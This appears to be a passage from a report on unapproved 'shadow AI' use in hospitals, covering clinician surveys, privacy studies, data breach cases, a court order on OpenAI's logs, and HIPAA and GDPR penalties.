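Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells reference software to clinicians, surveyed American hospital staff about "shadow AI", the industry's name for AI tools that staff use without approval. The *Future Health Index 2026* (2026) from Philips, which sells medical equipment, covers personal AI tools, and Health Populi's *AI is expanding healthcare access* (2026) describes the index's sample. Imprivata, which sells login software, surveyed 250 American health care leaders, according to Brinsa's *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (2026). Gliadkovskaya's *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (2026) reports that survey's main result. Pogorelec's *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (2026) describes a survey by Paubox, which sells secure email, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Shadow AI goes 'mainstream'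 in healthcare* covers one by Black Book, a market research firm.

A British survey of general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) has a more neutral origin. The Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, wrote the questions for the Royal College of General Practitioners' annual survey, according to the college's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work*. The trust published the results in *AI: how can general practice make the best use of it?* Optum UK, a health services company, partly funded the accompanying focus groups, according to DJS Research's *Just over a quarter of GPs now use AI in the workplace* (2025).

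| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolters Kluwer | 518 US clinicians and administrators, December 2025 | Unauthorised AI tools at work | Nearly 20% had used one, and 40% had come across one |
| Black Book, in Becker's Hospital Review | 136 front-line staff | Generic tools such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, for work, in the last month | 58% had used one |
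| Philips | 2,011 health professionals in ten countries, February to April 2026 | Personal AI tools when workplace options fall short | 64% used them |
| Imprivata, in Gliadkovskaya | 250 US leaders, reported September 2026 | AI tools or agents that the organisation deployed without formal IT approval | 72% said this happened at least occasionally |
| Paubox, in Pogorelec | 151 leaders, reported November 2026 | AI-built tools that handled patient data without IT or security knowing | 70% had found one |
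| Nuffield Trust and RCGP | 2,108 UK GPs, 2025 | AI in clinical practice, and who supplied it | 28% used AI, and 15% used a tool they had obtained themselves |

The results range from 15% to 72% mostly because the questions differ. Imprivata's 72% is a share of organisations, and a hospital of 10,000 staff could be counted because of one unapproved pilot. Philips' 64% applies only where the workplace tools don't meet a clinician's needs. Black Book's 58% includes Copilot, which many hospitals license, so some of those staff were probably following the rules. The two questions closest to individual unapproved use gave 15% in Britain and nearly 20% in the United States. A reasonable guess for 2025 is therefore that about one clinician in six used unapproved tools, although half of Wolters Kluwer's sample were administrators.

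Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a similar overall figure for British GPs from a separate academic survey, in which 95% of GPs reported no formal training.

Using an unapproved tool doesn't necessarily disclose anything about a patient. A doctor who asks ChatGPT about a drug's side effects without mentioning a patient may break a hospital rule but doesn't break privacy law. In Black Book's survey, 17% of staff who used unapproved tools admitted that they sometimes or often included identifiable patient data, and another 27% said they did so rarely, "but it might slip". If these users are the 58% in the table, there are about 79 of them, and the 17% is about 13 people. With so few answers, the true share could easily be anywhere from 10% to 26%. Staff also have good reason to understate it, since saying yes comes close to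 admitting a breach.

### What doctors actually typed

*Physician Use of Large Language Models*, by Qiu, Tang and colleagues, is based on real queries rather than self-reports. A company in Xiamen, China, ran a website that gave doctors free access to OpenAI's models. It supplied 106,942 queries that 989 users had sent between August 2023 and April 2024, with their consent. The researchers searched them for personal information using pattern matching, Microsoft's Presidio software and ChatGPT. They found sensitive information in 2,866 queries (2.68%), mostly requests for help with writing and editing, and concluded that the risk to privacy appeared low.

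The problem looks larger when measured per user than per query. The same figures come to 2.9 sensitive queries per user in less than eight months. At that rate, a hospital with 1,000 doctors would produce about 2,900 in the same period. Not all of them would concern patients, but each one that did would be a presumed breach under HIPAA if it went to a company without a BAA.

The rate in ordinary hospital use could be higher or lower. Only 12% of the queries concerned clinical practice, and nearly half of the users were under 25, which is young for a practising doctor. The users had also agreed to let the company collect their queries, which may have made them more careful. Models in 2024 accepted less text than today's, so a doctor had less reason to paste a whole chart.

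### Why staff go around the approved tools

Half of the respondents to Wolters Kluwer's survey gave faster work as a reason for using unauthorised tools. Clinicians ranked curiosity slightly above better functions as a reason. One in ten respondents had used such a tool for direct patient care.

*Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) examines why doctors use unapproved AI, based on written answers from 357 Swedish doctors in the winter of 2023 to 2024. The researchers noticed this use while coding answers to general questions about AI, and then restarted the analysis. Doctors described using ChatGPT, mostly through personal accounts on their own devices, to get second opinions on rare cases, write to patients, cut paperwork and keep up with research. The sample included only doctors who already used AI, so it can't show how common unapproved use is.

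The Swedish doctors often said they were making up for gaps in the hospital's systems. Petersson and colleagues conclude that prohibition alone won't work. Rader and Brownstein (2026), in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, agree that doctors adopt these tools faster than health systems can evaluate them, and want hospitals to speed up their reviews while keeping them open to scrutiny. Duke's review of Scout took about four months, which is quick for a hospital, but a doctor can open ChatGPT in ten seconds.

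Some staff don't know the AI rules. In Wolters Kluwer's survey, 29% of clinicians and 17% of administrators were aware of the main AI policies, even though administrators were three times as likely to help write them. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* found that 51% of staff who knew of policies also knew of a list of approved and unapproved tools.

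The television station KTVZ reports that the marketing language on some unapproved tools has led doctors to believe they can safely upload patient records. Iliana Peters, a lawyer who used to lead HIPAA enforcement at HHS, said no company can accurately call itself HIPAA compliant. Carolyn Kaufman, a resident physician at Stanford, said patient information was reaching unauthorised chatbots, though she had never uploaded any herself.

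Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because doctors see a difference between outside tools and those their institution provides. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. Of these, 71% were somewhat or very concerned about patient privacy with outside tools, compared with 42% for institutional ones. Many of them presumably use outside tools anyway because nothing else meets their needs. This favours supplying a good approved tool over running another training course, but none of these surveys tested whether approved tools replace outside ones. A hospital could test this fairly easily by counting visits to public chatbots from its network before and after it launches its own.

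### Software that staff build with AI

Staff can now also write their own software with an AI coding assistant. A ward manager might ask one for a program that tracks beds, and paste in real rows from a patient list to show what the data looks like. The assistant's vendor then has the data, even if no one uses the program. In the Paubox survey, 93% of leaders said real patient information reached coding assistants at least some of the time, and seven in ten said this happened frequently or usually.

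Nearly nine in ten of the same leaders said that security or compliance staff always or usually reviewed AI-written code that touches patient data, but seven in ten had found a tool that nobody had told IT about. Pogorelec points out that both can be true, because a review covers only the code that someone submits. Similarly, a check for a BAA covers only the tools that someone reports.

More than half of the leaders in the Paubox survey said AI-generated code had contributed to passwords or keys being written into programs, and about half linked it to exposed patient data or insecure storage. These are managers' impressions, and Paubox profits from worry about data security. The advice to test with invented data and make the tools enforce that rule is still sound. Although 93% of the leaders said they had trained at least some staff in safe use, 93% also reported real data reaching the assistants.

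### What patients know

The AMA reports that 81% of physicians use AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 US adults from 22 to 28 June 2026. Of these, 16% said a doctor or other provider had ever used AI in their care, 37% said none had, and 46% weren't sure.

Ashoo (2026) explains in *Disclosure Without Control* that these figures measure different things. The AMA showed physicians a list of 17 uses. Of those surveyed, 72% said they had incorporated at least one, and 9% weren't sure which ones their practice offered. The AMA added the two to get 81%, so it is fairer to compare 72% with its 2023 figure of 38%, which is still nearly double. The most common use, summarising medical research (39%), needs no patient data, and a patient would have no reason to notice it.

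The AMA doesn't report how many doctors use a tool that receives patients' records, which is the relevant figure for privacy. The most common use that normally requires a patient's details is writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, at 30%, so the share is probably between roughly 30% and 72%. Even the lower figure is well above 16%, but that is a share of patients, which needn't match a share of doctors.

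Patients want to know more about AI use than they do now. In Pew's survey, 72% said it was extremely or very important for a provider to tell them about AI use, the same share wanted to know if AI took notes during an appointment, and 53% thought they had little or no say. *Data privacy concerns could hold patients back from using AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports another survey, for Wolters Kluwer, in which patients were less willing to use AI for health care if it needed their health information.

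US states differ on when patients must be told about AI use. California requires a notice on some AI-written messages to patients, but exempts those that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed, so a discharge letter that a doctor checks doesn't need one. Ashoo contrasts this with Texas, which requires disclosure when a provider uses AI in relation to a health care service or treatment. Patients' awareness also affects enforcement, because patients who don't know that a model processed their chart have no reason to complain about it.

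### What researchers report

Published research also provides evidence of practice that doesn't depend on surveys. *Considerations for Patient Privacy of Large Language Models in Health Care* (2025), a scoping review, searched two databases for papers from January 2022 to 20 July 2025 and included 464 that used patients' information with language models. It excluded studies of public datasets such as MIMIC, so most of the included papers used hospitals' own records.

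| What the papers reported | Studies | Share of 464 |
|---|---|---|
| No technique for protecting privacy | 178 | 38.4% |
| Nothing about patients' consent or a waiver of it | 148 | 31.9% |
| No ethics approval | 45 | 9.7% |
| Nothing clear about where the model ran | 245 | 52.8% |
| Compliance with HIPAA, the GDPR or both | 52 | 11.2% |
| An assessment of how well de-identification had worked | 6 | 1.3% |
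| Measures against re-identification | 9 | 1.9% |

A team may use a safeguard without reporting it, and the reviewers acknowledge that they could judge only what authors wrote down. Some of the 178 may have run a model inside the hospital, where de-identification matters less. But only 70 papers in the review reported a purely local model, so local processing explains the gap only if many more teams used one without reporting it.

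ChatGPT appears in 341 of the review's studies, and OpenAI offered no version of it that a hospital could run itself. Only 149 papers reported using a cloud or external service, so at least 192 used ChatGPT without clearly reporting that the model ran on another company's machines. Readers of those papers can't tell whether the team used a consumer account or an API under a BAA, so they can't tell whether the disclosure was lawful.

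Of the 158 papers that relied on de-identification alone, 116 didn't explain how they did it. Only nine papers in the review reported removing indirect identifiers, such as a rare job. Only six assessed how well de-identification had worked, so readers mostly have to trust the tools. Tools tested on real notes have missed from 1% to more than 25% of identifiers.

### Four cases

In August 2024 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had received several reports of breaches in which employees had given personal data to AI chatbots. In one, someone at a GP practice, which the authority didn't name, had entered patients' medical data. This broke the practice's rules, but no technical safeguard prevented it. The authority advised organisations to make clear agreements with staff about chatbots and, if they allow them, to arrange with the provider that it won't store the data staff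 enter.

Brinsa describes a breach at an Ontario hospital that involved no hacking and no decision to use AI. On 23 September 2024, an AI note-taker joined an online meeting about liver patients through the personal calendar of a doctor who had left 15 months earlier. The hospital had not removed the doctor from the recurring invitation, and nobody in the meeting checked who, or what, had joined. The note-taker transcribed the discussion of seven patients and emailed the summary and transcript to 65 people, 12 of whom no longer worked there. Ontario's privacy commissioner made recommendations, including that the hospital ask the note-taker's maker to delete the data. A BAA or its Canadian equivalent would not have helped, because the hospital had no relationship with that company.

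The third case involved Serviceaide, a vendor that Catholic Health, a hospital group in Buffalo, New York, had chosen to supply AI-based support software. From 19 September to 5 November 2024, a Serviceaide database holding information on 483,126 patients was open to the internet. The company found no evidence that anyone had copied the data but couldn't rule it out, and it reported the breach to HHS in May 2025, about six months after finding the problem. The cause was an ordinary mistake in configuring storage, and the model played no part. A hospital that reviews only the model's behaviour could miss a fault like this, and a vendor's certificate wouldn't necessarily reveal it.

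In March 2026 attackers stole the publishing credentials of LiteLLM, the gateway program that Saint-Luc and Keio use, and put two altered releases on the public index of Python software. The altered code searched each machine for passwords, cloud credentials and keys, and sent them to the attackers. The index's operators withdrew the releases within hours. A hospital that had installed one on its gateway would have had to replace every key the gateway held and check whether anyone had already used them to read stored files or logs.

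Two precautions would have limited the damage. A hospital can keep its gateway software on an exact version, as it does with a model, and wait before installing a new one. It can also let the gateway connect only to its model vendors' addresses, which makes it harder to send stolen keys elsewhere.

### When a court orders the vendor to keep the logs

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and argued that chats users had deleted might contain evidence. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve until further notice all output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had asked it to delete.

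OpenAI explained at the time which customers the order affected:

| Affected | Not affected |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu |
| API customers without zero data retention | API customers using zero data retention endpoints |

OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to hold some data it had already saved from April to September that year. In November the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers suing it 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

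The preservation order covered neither of the products that OpenAI's 2024 healthcare addendum allowed for patient data, so it would not have affected a hospital that followed the addendum. The patients at risk were those whose notes had been entered into personal accounts. If a doctor pasted in a note in June 2025 and deleted the chat that evening, OpenAI still had to keep it, so the hospital could no longer argue that the copy would be gone within 30 days.

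The same order would cover more text today, because vendors' newer terms for patient data allow more stored copies, such as OpenAI's batch files and Anthropic's 30-day copy of text sent to Covered Models. A court order overrides the vendor's retention limits, so only text the vendor never stored is safe from such an order.

If the monitoring copy is moved to the hospital's own storage, anyone who wants a court to order the release of the text would have to seek that order against the hospital, which knows the patients and can object on their behalf. But a patient who sues the hospital over a wrong dose could reasonably ask for the prompt and the draft from its logs, and Duke's logs contain both. These records can help the patient, and sometimes the hospital. Hospitals should therefore consider lawsuits when deciding how long to keep their logs.

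### Penalties

The well-known penalties for passing patient data to technology companies involve older technology than language models. In July 2016 Oregon Health & Science University agreed to pay HHS $2.7 million after trainee doctors kept spreadsheets on more than 3,000 patients in Google's online storage, although the university had no BAA with Google. The settlement also covered stolen computers. Pasting patient notes into ChatGPT without a BAA is the same violation as storing the spreadsheets with Google. In August 2024 Sweden's data protection authority fined the pharmacy chain Apoteket 37 million kronor and its competitor Apohem 8 million because tracking software on their websites had sent customers' data to Meta.

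Authorities have acted on hospital AI for reasons other than privacy. In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised patients' records at several of the state's large hospitals. The attorney general alleged that the company had made misleading claims about how rarely its summaries contained serious errors. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to disclose more about how it measures accuracy.

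Patients have also sued. A proposed class action filed in November 2025 accuses Sharp HealthCare in San Diego of recording appointments with an AI scribe without proper consent. It also alleges that some notes contained false statements that the patient had agreed.

It is much harder to establish whether HHS or a European authority has penalised a health body for sending data to a language model. No such case is as well established as the Oregon or Swedish ones, but public records could easily miss one. HHS publishes individual breach reports only when they affect 500 or more people, and it sorts them into broad categories, such as hacking or unauthorised disclosure, with none for AI. If a doctor pasted in one patient's note, the breach would appear only in a yearly total. HHS also closes most investigations without a penalty. In Europe, Germany alone has a data protection authority for almost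 every state, and many decisions are never published or are published without names.

The lack of a famous case is weak evidence that hospitals are complying, because regulators can only act on breaches that somebody notices and reports. A note pasted into a personal phone leaves no trace on the hospital's systems. Penalties also come late. The Oregon spreadsheets came to light in 2013, three years before the settlement. HHS has six years from a violation to seek a penalty, so it could still act in 2030 on a violation from 2024.

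Hospitals such as Duke and Stanford have publicly described sending tens of thousands of requests containing patient data to commercial models, under contracts and with the approval of their own reviewers. Regulators could find this practice without a leak or a complaint, so the lack of a famous enforcement case is some evidence that they do not consider it unlawful in itself.

An American hospital may be most exposed to penalties over its risk analysis. HIPAA requires that analysis to be accurate and thorough, as Paula Stannard, who directs the HHS office that enforces the law, stressed in Pogorelec's article. If staff paste a patient's note into a tool the hospital didn't know about, the hospital can't have analysed that tool, so HHS could penalise it for the missing analysis without deciding anything about language models.
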